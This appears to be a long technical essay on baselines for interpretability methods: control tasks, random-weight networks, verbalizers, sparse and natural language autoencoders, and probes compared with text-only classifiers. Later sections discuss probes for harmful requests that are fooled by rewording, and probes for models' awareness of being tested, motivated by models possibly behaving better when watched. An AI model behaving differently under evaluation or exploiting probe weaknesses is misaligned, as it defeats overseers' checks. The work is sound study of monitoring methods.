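A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo labelled 97.2% of words with the right part of speech and got 71.2% right on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so it could have achieved its accuracy on the real task largely by memorising words. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity.

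Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first two layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise. Conditional probing later dealt with this by giving the word to both of the probes it compares.

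The control task is based on the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. The representation itself may help, for example by making words easy to tell apart. The paper's probe, which queries the language model through a prompt, reached 74.48% on such a control task, 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion.

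Researchers still use control tasks, and Barez and colleagues include them in their survey as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to activations from a language model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching such an activation into another run will lead to success. Activations from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often than those from late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained a second set of probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

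### Random weights compared with missing internals

High selectivity suggests that a probe did not simply memorise the task, but it does not show that the probe extracts anything a reader could not work out from the text. A competent reader can tag parts of speech without seeing any activations, as the data-processing inequality would suggest.

The random-weights control is more closely related to the input-only baseline. If a method scores as well on a fully randomised network as on the trained target, someone with only the input could reach the same score by creating a random network, running the text through it and applying the method to the result. A method that fails to beat the random-weights control therefore fails to beat at least one possible input-only baseline.

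A method that beats the random-weights control may still fail to beat an input-only baseline. On the earlier question about American currency, a verbalizer would probably produce nonsense from a random network's activations, so it would score much better on the trained network. But a language model that reads only the sentence can also answer "dollar".

A higher score on a trained network than on one with random weights therefore rules out the explanation that any network of the same design would have passed on enough of the input for the method to work out the answer. The answer might still be one that trained models in general can produce. An input-only baseline tests this, provided the predictor that reads the input is good enough. Giving each word its most frequent tag is also an input-only baseline, but a weak one, because it ignores the neighbouring words, and even an untrained LSTM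 passes on information about those.

### Graph explanations

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds. A graph neural network classifies nodes or whole graphs by passing information along the edges, and an explanation method marks the edges that mattered to a prediction. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) evaluated their method, GNNExplainer, on synthetic graphs where the edges it should mark seemed clear in advance.

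One of these datasets, BA-Shapes, is a random graph of 300 nodes with 80 five-node "houses" attached and some random edges added. Each house is a square with a triangular roof. The network has to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside the houses. For a node in a house, the benchmark treats that house's six edges as the correct explanation.

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, pointed out that trivial graph heuristics can find such edges. In BA-Shapes, one can take the edges nearest the node in question. These are mostly the right ones, because no two nodes of a house are more than two steps apart and few edges lead out of the house. The heuristic uses only the graph and the name of the node, so it would give the same answer if the neural network had random weights.

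Faber and colleagues also found that the network may not use the edges that the benchmark counts as correct. For example, it might recognise a house from only some of its edges. A faithful method would then mark only those edges and lose points for omitting the rest, while the distance heuristic would mark every edge of the house. The benchmark can therefore rank a method that ignores the network above one that describes it accurately. They proposed three replacement benchmarks, which involve detecting patterns, detecting communities of nodes, and handling evidence that counts against a class.

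### Simulation tests

In a simulation test, a person or a second model receives an explanation and predicts the target model's output. A good explanation should make the target easier to predict, but anyone who can do the target's task can already predict much of its behaviour. If a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative and is right 90% of the time, an observer who judges every review correctly will predict its output 90% of the time without any explanation. If the observer reaches 92% with explanations, the explanations have added only 2 points. Experimenters therefore need to measure the observer's accuracy from the input alone and subtract it.

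Subtraction doesn't remove the second problem, which is that an explanation can leak the answer. "This review is positive because the writer liked the film" tells the observer what the classifier said, but hardly why. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, designed a score to deal with this. Their observer is a language model, a choice they checked in two experiments with people. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can predict the target's output from the explanation alone, without the input. They compute the gain from explanations separately for the leaking and the non-leaking items and average the two:

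LAS = ½ (*G*_leaking + *G*_non-leaking),

where *G* is the observer's accuracy with the input and the explanation minus its accuracy with the input alone.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 items have leaking explanations. On those 80, the observer gets 60 right from the input alone and all 80 with the explanation, a gain of 25 points. On the other 20, it gets 12 right either way, a gain of zero. The plain gain overall is 20 points, but the adjusted score is 12.5. The adjustment stops leaking explanations from dominating the score merely because they are common, but it does not remove their contribution. Here they account for the whole score, so the two gains are worth reporting separately.

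Hase and colleagues tested explanations of answers to commonsense questions and natural language inference judgements. One of their methods scored roughly as well as explanations people had written for the same datasets. Those people were explaining the correct answers and had no access to the target model. An explanation can therefore score this well by making the task clearer to the observer, without any information from the target's internals. The score measures how much an explanation helps with prediction, which it can do without describing how the target reached its answer.

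### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers now use automated simulation tests to score descriptions of individual parts of a language model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had a language model describe the passages that activate a neuron. They then predicted the neuron's activity from the description and compared the prediction with the actual activity.

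Researchers often apply such tests to sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of components, or latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one concept the model has learned.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had a language model describe each one. They then gave a language model the description and passages with certain words marked, and had it judge whether the marked words were the ones that activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random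 versions overlapped. The random versions of the smaller models scored comparatively low.

They also ran the trained model on noise, replacing each incoming token's vector with new random numbers every time the token occurred. The descriptions then scored close to chance. So a good score required a consistent link between the text and the activations, but the largest model did not need to be trained for its descriptions to score well.

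Much of this comes from latents that respond to single words. A random transformer still gives each word a consistent starting vector, so a latent can learn to respond to that word. One latent from a randomised Pythia model was most active on "tasks" and another on "small". A description of such a latent can be accurate even though it only identifies which word was in the input. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across different words. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers, while latents from random models still responded to only one or a few words. Some latents of the trained model responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions, which the average score does not show.

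Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that sparse autoencoders find some of what a model has learned. They note that an earlier study of transformers trained on chess found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that rare words in language already line up with concepts before any network processes them, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork may not be rare in the same way.

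*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the target model trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder. One version fixed the directions that the latents represent at random values, and another did the same to the patterns that activate them. A softer version let each direction change during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. According to the abstract, these baselines matched ordinary autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B in description accuracy (0.87 against 0.90), finding a latent for a given concept (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

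The softer version accounts for much of this match, and its restriction is looser than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction that was unrelated at first, so it can learn a good deal. The stricter versions fell further behind ordinary training. They scored between 0.57 and 0.63 on editing facts, and when the activating patterns were random, only about 30% of the latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7. But on finding a latent for a concept, even fixed random directions reached 0.70, the same as ordinary training at that setting. This test picks the best of 73,728 latents, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that among so many, some will match a concept by chance.

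They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known components to check directly what the autoencoders had found. In the more realistic of two settings, where some components were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the components, nearly all among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

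## Testing verbalizers against the plain text and against reconstructed text

Verbalizers answer questions in words, so the obvious baseline is a language model that reads the target's input and answers the same questions. Li and colleagues compared two verbalizers, Patchscopes and LIT, with this baseline. They also tested a model that read only a reconstruction of the input, which another model had produced from the activations.

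### How Patchscopes and LIT work

Patchscopes copies one token's activation from one layer of the target (the source layer) into the verbalizer's prompt, for example in place of "x" in "The official currency of x". It needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target, because the verbalizer's later layers can then use the activation directly. For a verbalizer from another model family, the experimenter first has to fit an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) from the target's activations to the verbalizer's.

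Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), from Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains the verbalizer. It takes the activations of all the input's tokens from one layer of the target, inserts them into the verbalizer's first layer, and adds a question. The training questions come from the LatentQA dataset and include "How will the assistant express itself?" The answers are known from the text the target was processing, such as an instruction to the assistant. Training therefore rewards the verbalizer for recovering the text, whether or not it learns anything else about the target.

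LIT gives one answer for each source layer, while Patchscopes gets 32 attempts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one for each layer where the activation can be inserted.

### Facts that the text-only model also knew

Li and colleagues used six categories of facts: a country's currency, a dish's country of origin, an athlete's position, an athlete's sport, the company behind a product and the constellation of a star. The inputs were short text fragments, such as "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin". Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B each served as both target and verbalizer. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared within the first 20 tokens, and the scores are averages over source layers 1 to 15. The text-only baseline was the same model without activations or extra training, given the fragment followed by the question.

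| Category | Llama: LIT | Llama: Patchscopes | Llama: text only | Ministral: LIT | Ministral: Patchscopes | Ministral: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Dish's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
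| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On average, the text-only model tied with LIT on Llama, beat it on Ministral, and beat Patchscopes by a wide margin on both. Li and colleagues concluded that these questions do not require privileged knowledge.

The averages obscure LIT's lead in two categories on Llama, where it beat the text-only model by 7 points on athletes' positions and by 8 on their sports. Both differences were statistically significant. On Ministral, LIT was 2 points ahead on positions but 5 behind on sports. The averages weight every category equally, although these two are the largest, with 1,344 and 1,088 items, and there are only 36 dishes. If categories were weighted by their number of items, LIT would lead on Llama by about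 71% to 66%, but the text-only model would still lead on Ministral by about 69% to 66%. So most of the benchmark can be passed from the text, but LIT's lead on positions needs another explanation.

The 20-token limit is a possible explanation, but Li and colleagues' results give it little support. They mention the limit as a handicap for the text-based systems, because LIT has learned to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model may begin with a preamble and run out of tokens before it reaches the answer. However, a text reader that they trained on the LatentQA questions did worse on athletes than an untrained one.

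The Patchscopes scores are unstable. Patchscopes' average score on Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran the same experiment one input at a time instead of in parallel on several processors. The new average is still well below the text-only model's 0.64, but the sports score reached 0.86, above the text-only model's 0.76. A high score on sports is weak evidence, though, because it comes from 32 attempts at a question with few likely answers.

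The wording of the question also affects the answer. For the fragment about the coin, LIT answered that the official currency of New Zealand is "the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", as one would expect if it had recovered the fragment's words and was answering from them. Asked for the "monetary unit" instead, it gave the New Zealand dollar. When the question included the claim that the currency must be the shekel, its answer agreed. Averaged over four harmless rewordings, accuracy at source layer 15 fell by 4.4 points for LIT and 1.4 for Patchscopes. Questions containing a wrong answer lowered LIT's accuracy considerably more.

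Using a verbalizer from a different model family than the target could help separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations at layer 15, and LIT's accuracy fell sharply, for example from 0.79 to 0.00 on currencies and from 0.84 to 0.20 on sports. Given a fragment about paella in the Balearic Islands, the verbalizer named Japan as the dish's country of origin. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate.

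### Answering from a reconstruction

The text-only model can answer most of the questions from the input alone, but a verbalizer receives activations instead of the input. It could answer the questions the same way only if the input can be recovered from those activations. Nikolaou and colleagues had shown that this is possible in principle. Li and colleagues tested whether an ordinary trained model can recover the input well enough to pass the benchmark.

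Li and colleagues trained a model, called an inverter, to reconstruct the original text from layer 15 activations. The training data were 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web documents for search engine research, and did not include the benchmark. A language model then answered the benchmark questions from the reconstructed text, with no access to the activations. The inverter's output might conceivably contain other information about the target, but they think this unlikely because training rewarded only exact reproduction of the text.

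Reconstructions from the activations of all tokens were almost perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. With only the last token's activation, which is roughly what Patchscopes receives, the better of two inverters scored 13. It tended to preserve the kind of sentence but lose the names. For example, it turned "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Both are football grounds, so a reader of the reconstruction could still name the sport.

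For the comparison with the verbalizers, Li and colleagues also report LIT and Patchscopes at source layer 15 alone, with Patchscopes limited to one insertion layer and therefore one attempt. The Llama results below use an untrained language model to read the reconstructions.

| Category | LIT | Text rebuilt from all tokens | Patchscopes, one attempt | Text rebuilt from one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
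| Currency | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Dish's country | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Athlete's position | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Product's company | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Star's constellation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Li and colleagues write that inversion always outperforms verbalization under these conditions, but LIT beat inversion on positions and sports and tied it on constellations. With a reader trained on LatentQA questions, the reconstructions also lost to LIT on companies. On Ministral, LIT won on positions and, narrowly, on dishes. The claim is much closer to true for Patchscopes on Llama, where the trained reader beat Patchscopes in every category and the untrained reader lost only on constellations, by one point.

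The comparison changed again when Patchscopes had its usual 32 attempts. The text rebuilt from one token then scored higher than Patchscopes on currencies, dishes and companies, but lower on positions, sports and constellations. On constellations it scored 0.05, against 0.28 for Patchscopes. This compares a single reconstruction with the best of 32 outputs, so the lower scores do not show that Patchscopes extracted anything beyond the text.

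The results for all tokens are also relevant to LIT's lead on athletes. The untrained reader scored within a point of the text-only baseline in every category, so the reconstruction had lost almost nothing. When Li and colleagues trained the reader on LatentQA, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.39 on sports and from 0.58 to 0.52 on positions, so training on the same questions did not give a text reader LIT's advantage. The activations may have helped LIT on these items, perhaps because the target had already identified the athlete and what he or she played. But Li and colleagues did not investigate this, and a better-trained text reader might still close the gap.

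They repeated the inversion at layer 7. Accuracy with the reconstructions from all tokens was similar to that at layer 15, while accuracy with those from a single token was mostly lower. This suggests that information about the earlier text accumulates in the last token's activation over the first 15 layers.

A system that can only reconstruct the input text and answer from that scores similarly to LIT and Patchscopes in most categories, but this doesn't prove that either one reconstructs the text internally.

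### Tasks other than question answering

In two further experiments, Li and colleagues had verbalizers describe or name a person. They used the shuffled version of their invented biographies, in which a name gives no hint of the person's country or tastes.

For the descriptions, the target processed only a person's name. The verbalizer's prompt listed a few other names with a description of each and ended with a placeholder for the copied activation. Li and colleagues scored the output from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the person's true attributes. When neither model had been trained on the biographies, the score was between 0.05 and 0.07, depending on the layer. Training only the target on them changed the score by no more than 0.01. The score rose to between 0.21 and 0.38 only when the verbalizer had been trained on them too. Li and colleagues infer that most of the knowledge comes from the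 verbalizer. The experiment did not test this directly by pairing a verbalizer trained on the biographies with a target that was not. The results do show that a verbalizer without this training did not recover what the target had learned.

The naming task reversed the direction: the target's prompt listed a person's country and favourite things and ended "Their name is", and the verbalizer had to supply the name. The verbalizer gave the full name in 15–19% of cases when both models had been trained on the shuffled biographies, and in none when the verbalizer had been trained on the unshuffled version instead.

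This verbalizer did produce a correct first name or surname in up to 14% of cases in the last layers when it read the activations of a target trained on the shuffled biographies, compared with 0% for a target trained on the unshuffled ones. The verbalizer and the prompt were the same, so the difference must come from the target's weights. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the target was about to output the first name, and the verbalizer merely completed the target's computation because the activation went into the same layer of a closely related model. The logit lens would do this more simply. The information was missing from the input, but anyone with black-box access could have obtained it by letting the target finish its sentence.

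### Natural language autoencoders

LIT needs training questions with known answers, which are hard to find for an activation except in the text that produced it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed at the AI company Anthropic, that doesn't need these answers. It judges a description by whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

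An autoencoder compresses its input and then restores it. In a natural language autoencoder, the compressed form is text. A verbalizer receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it, without being asked a question. A second model, the reconstructor, receives only these paragraphs and outputs a vector meant to match the activation. Both start as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to produce better vectors from those descriptions.

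If *h* is the true activation, *ĥ* its reconstruction and *h̄* the average activation over a large body of text, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖².

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Outputting the average every time, whatever the description, scores 0.

The score does not require the description to be readable or true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that training was unstable if it began with plain copies of the target, whose descriptions of activations were nonsense. So they first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise text snippets, and trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the snippet's last activation. This stage brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty for straying too far from the starting point helped keep the descriptions readable. The verbalizer thus starts out summarising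 the input, and its descriptions keep the style of those summaries through the later training.

### Why quoting the input scores well

If the verbalizer recovered the input word for word and wrote it down, the reconstructor, which started as the first layers of the target, could run the text through those layers and obtain the original activation. The score would be close to 1, even though the description didn't include what the target had computed from the text. Descriptions are too short to quote long inputs in full, but the last few words and the general topic may account for much of the activation.

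Researchers outside Anthropic retrained natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, using either the full initial summaries or only their last paragraphs. Each summary has two or three paragraphs, and the last one quotes the end of the snippet and predicts what should follow. The autoencoder scored 0.70 with the full summaries and 0.67 with only the last paragraph, the latter after a shorter run of reinforcement learning.

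They also asked Claude to write summaries containing only false statements. Claude mostly complied, but it almost always quoted the final words correctly. The resulting autoencoder reached 0.68. Another Claude model judged only 0.7% of the claims in its descriptions to be true of the text, compared with 7.6% for the autoencoder with ordinary summaries. That 7.6% was down from 21% before reinforcement learning, so the descriptions became less true as the reconstructions improved. The correct final words probably carried much of the information. The false statements may also have worked as a code, since a reconstructor can learn to use any statement that varies consistently with the input.

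This was a small model with little training data. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 made correct claims much more often. It was right in 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about particular entities and 24% of those about details. Its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61, so a higher score does not mean that an autoencoder's claims are more accurate.

The score's denominator is also a problem because it measures how far activations lie from the average over all kinds of text, and much of that distance may reflect the topic. Suppose that 70% of the variance lies between topics and 30% between texts on the same topic. A description that gives only the topic, such as "a maths problem" or "a recipe", could then score 0.7 without distinguishing one maths problem from another. A stricter test uses inputs of a single kind and compares the reconstructions with the average activation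 for inputs of that kind.

Another group applied this test to published autoencoders for open models, using about 900 school mathematics competition problems. Qwen2.5-7B solved 39 of the 123 easiest. The autoencoder's reconstruction was closer to the true activation than the constant was on only 10 of those 39. Much of the deficit came from a single error common to all the reconstructions. After the researchers corrected for it, more than three quarters of the reconstructions beat the constant. The descriptions therefore carried some information about which problem the model was working on. But when the researchers varied only the key number in a problem, the reconstructions hardly tracked the change.

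The researchers wanted to know whether the descriptions revealed intermediate steps of a calculation. Some mentioned a suitable formula or an intermediate value. But reconstructions from these descriptions were no better than one could reasonably achieve with descriptions invented from the problem and the model's answer. The reasoning in the descriptions may therefore have been an educated guess at how someone would get from the problem to the answer.

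### Evidence for the descriptions

A reconstruction score cannot settle whether a description is informative, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not rely on it alone. They report that descriptions became more informative during training for three Claude models. For instance, the descriptions mentioned a user's gender or occupation when the context implied it. A reader could infer the same things from the context, so this result shows that the verbalizer recovers implicit content as well as quotations, but not that it provides anything a reader couldn't get from the text.

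An experiment with a poem tests whether the descriptions are causally connected to the output. Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and tended to end the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation at the line break. When this addition was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked about half the time.

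Adding an arbitrary vector can also change an output, so a control is useful. In the experiments with school mathematics, removing an apparent mistake from the description led Gemma, an open model from Google, to the correct answer on 11 of 65 problems. Adding a vector from a different problem did so on 10. The couplet is better evidence, because the output changed to the specific words the researchers had written into the description. It shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that the target uses. It is weaker evidence about the verbalizer, since a person who read about a carrot and "grab it" might also have guessed "rabbit".

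In one case from the testing of Opus 4.6, the verbalizer's descriptions came closer to providing information that the text lacks. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one transcript, the reply was in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions named the language well before the model wrote in it. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

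An ordinary reader of an English message would be unlikely to predict a reply in Russian, so the prediction depends on something about this model. But it might not have come from the activations. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target and may have the same tendency, so it could have reconstructed the English text and associated it with Russian as the target did. Giving the text to a copy of the verbalizer without the activation would distinguish between these explanations.

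Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions contain false claims. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king whom the text does not mention. They found that such errors usually fit the text's theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. They therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes. They based this approach on claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text, unlike claims about what the model is thinking.

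### Scoring a verbalizer against the source text

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses text inversion as its method. Its system, AVPO, reconstructs a text of up to 64 tokens from the text's last activation. A separate language model answers questions from the reconstruction, and a judge compares the answers with the original text. Half the questions are about the gist of the text and half are about a detail.

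The inverter first learns to reproduce the text. It then generates eight reconstructions per activation, and further training teaches it to prefer those that contain the right names and numbers and allow correct answers about the gist and the detail. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, this preference training raised the overall score from 0.46 to 0.61. On the same test, activation oracles scored 0.42, LIT 0.48 and Patchscopes 0.03. A much smaller inverter based on Qwen3-4B reached 0.62. So a model from another family can read Llama's activations if it has a suitable trained adapter, which suggests that the failure Li and colleagues saw came from training.

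The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain, because the model that judged the test answers also supplied the rewards during training. The inverter may have learned to produce outputs that this particular judge scores highly. Its outputs also became more repetitive, and more than a third of those from the Qwen3-4B inverter consisted largely of repeated phrases.

Zhao and colleagues used a different judge for two kinds of text that were not in the training data. They also reported a floor, the score of a model given no context, and a ceiling, the score of a model given the original text. AVPO scored 0.77 at identifying the intent of 250 harmful requests. The best of three earlier verbalizers scored 0.66, the floor was 0.07 and the ceiling was 0.99. Most of the information about intent must therefore have come from the activation, not from the judge's or the reader's prior expectations.

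On 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, AVPO got the patient's sex right 70% of the time, which is exactly the floor, while the earlier verbalizers were right 99–100% of the time. AVPO recovered only 3% of the names, and the best of the others recovered 9%. But the others invented a wrong name in 87–99% of cases, compared with 10% for AVPO, so AVPO would much less often mislead a user who did not know the original text.

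On such a test, a model that reads the input sets the upper bound on the score instead of serving as a competing baseline. The score measures how much of the text a given decoder can recover from a single activation, not what the target model knows or has concluded, and "faithful" in the paper's title means faithful to the source text. One of the paper's examples is a sentence about an awards ceremony hosted by Carl Reiner. If the target model had confused him with another host, a verbalizer would score higher by restoring the original sentence than by reporting the confusion.

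## Comparing probes with readers of the text

A probe outputs a label or a score, so its natural input-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same labelled examples but given the text instead of the activations. Researchers have trained probes to detect deceptive answers, harmful requests, upcoming factual errors and a model's awareness that it is being tested. In many of the datasets, a much simpler feature of the text also predicts the label, so a probe's success may not show that the model represents what the probe was trained to detect.

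### How a dataset gives away the label

Suppose researchers take 500 harmful requests from one collection and 500 harmless requests from another. The harmful ones mostly ask how to do something, while the harmless ones mostly ask for a summary or a poem. The researchers train a probe on a model's activations and a naive Bayes classifier that uses only which words occur in a request. The classifier compares how common each word is in the two groups and multiplies the ratios. The figures below, for four words, are invented.

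| Word | Harmful requests containing it | Harmless requests containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| how | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| make | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| bomb | 5% | 0.2% | 25 |
| bread | 0.2% | 2% | 0.1 |

For "How to make a bomb", the odds that the request is harmful are 6 × 3 × 25, or 450 to 1, leaving aside the other words. Suppose that naive Bayes and the probe are both right 98% of the time on new requests from the same two collections. The probe may have found the model's representation of harm, or traces of "how" and "make" in the activations. The request "How to make bread" would help distinguish these possibilities. Naive Bayes gives it odds of 6 × 3 × 0.1, or 1.8 to 1, and wrongly calls it harmful. A probe that had found a representation of harm would call it harmless. But the test set contains few such requests, because it comes from the same collections as the training set.

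Features other than the words can also make it possible to pass a benchmark from the input alone. Wrong answers may be longer than right ones, a model may make most of its errors on one topic, and test questions often come with options labelled A to D.

### Harmful requests

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *False Sense of Security*, using Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their probes, which used the last token's activation in the last layer, were more than 98% accurate on requests from the collections they had been trained on. A naive Bayes classifier, which used only the words, was between 84% and 100% accurate, and above 95% for most pairs of collections. The probes were somewhat more accurate in some cases, but most of their accuracy could be achieved from the words alone.

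The probes did far worse on unfamiliar datasets. Wang and colleagues trained each probe to separate Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, from one of two sets of harmful questions. The probes then recognised 79–95% of the harmless requests in a new set, but at most 43% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 31% of those in HarmBench, where one probe recognised none. They may have missed these requests because the harmful training examples were questions, while HarmBench and AdvBench mostly contain instructions, as Alpaca does.

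Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8–37% of these requests as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless content, accuracy recovered to 83–100%. The probes also misclassified as harmful 40–80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

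These experiments show what the probes learned, but the activations may contain more. If harm and phrasing predict the label equally well in training, a probe can use either, even if the model represents both. A language model reading the text would presumably classify a question about bread as harmless. Even naive Bayes, a weak baseline, performed well enough to undermine the original scores.

### Awareness of being tested

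If a model can tell tests from ordinary use, it may behave better in tests, so several groups have looked for signs of this awareness in activations. They usually train a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' messages, which differ in layout as well as purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied purpose and layout separately, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

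Devbunova first trained a probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and user messages of matching length. Devbunova then used it to classify user messages that another model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or word problems, and opening turns from a dialogue benchmark, which look like ordinary conversation. The table gives the share of each group that a probe labelled as a test.

| Text | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
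|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages in benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to recognise the layout. Rewriting user messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on the probe, so it was not responding to writing style.

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the difference in purpose, but it could also have learned which collection a text came from. The dialogue turns were shorter than the other texts, and the rewritten messages may have carried the style of the model that rewrote them. Neither probe labelled any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench as a test, although both datasets are benchmarks. Devbunova did not train a text classifier on the four groups, which would have shown how well such cues separate them.

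Matching the texts more closely removes some of these cues. The probe in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) comes from 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style, length and topic, so it is unlikely to rely on length or topic. One prompt in each pair sounds like a user asking for help, while the other is framed as an evaluation, for example by explicitly mentioning a benchmark or test. But a person could also recognize a test by reading "this is a benchmark", so the pairs cannot separate a model's awareness that it is being tested from its reading of those words.

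### Errors the question gives away

Some probes predict, before a model answers a factual question, whether its answer will be correct. Researchers have taken this as evidence that models have information about their own knowledge. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well a system can make this prediction from the question alone. They trained a classifier to predict Llama-3-8B's errors from the output of a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store many facts.

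The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The small encoder, given only the question, reached 0.83 on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and 0.67–0.70 on five other datasets.

Seo and colleagues explain how the text of a question can predict whether a model will answer it correctly. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, the topic predicts its errors. A question with only two possible answers is easier to get right by luck than an open one. Some datasets list only one of several correct answers, such as "physics" for the field of Daniel Bernoulli, and so count the others as errors. An extreme case is SelfAware, a dataset meant to test whether models know their limits. Models must recognise unanswerable questions,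 such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?", but each question has the same label for every model, whatever that model knows.

Seo and colleagues then removed the two-choice questions from some datasets or tested on topics that had not occurred in training.

| Dataset and change | Question only, before | Probe, before | Question only, after | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
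| HotpotQA, no two-choice questions | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Mintaka, both changes | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
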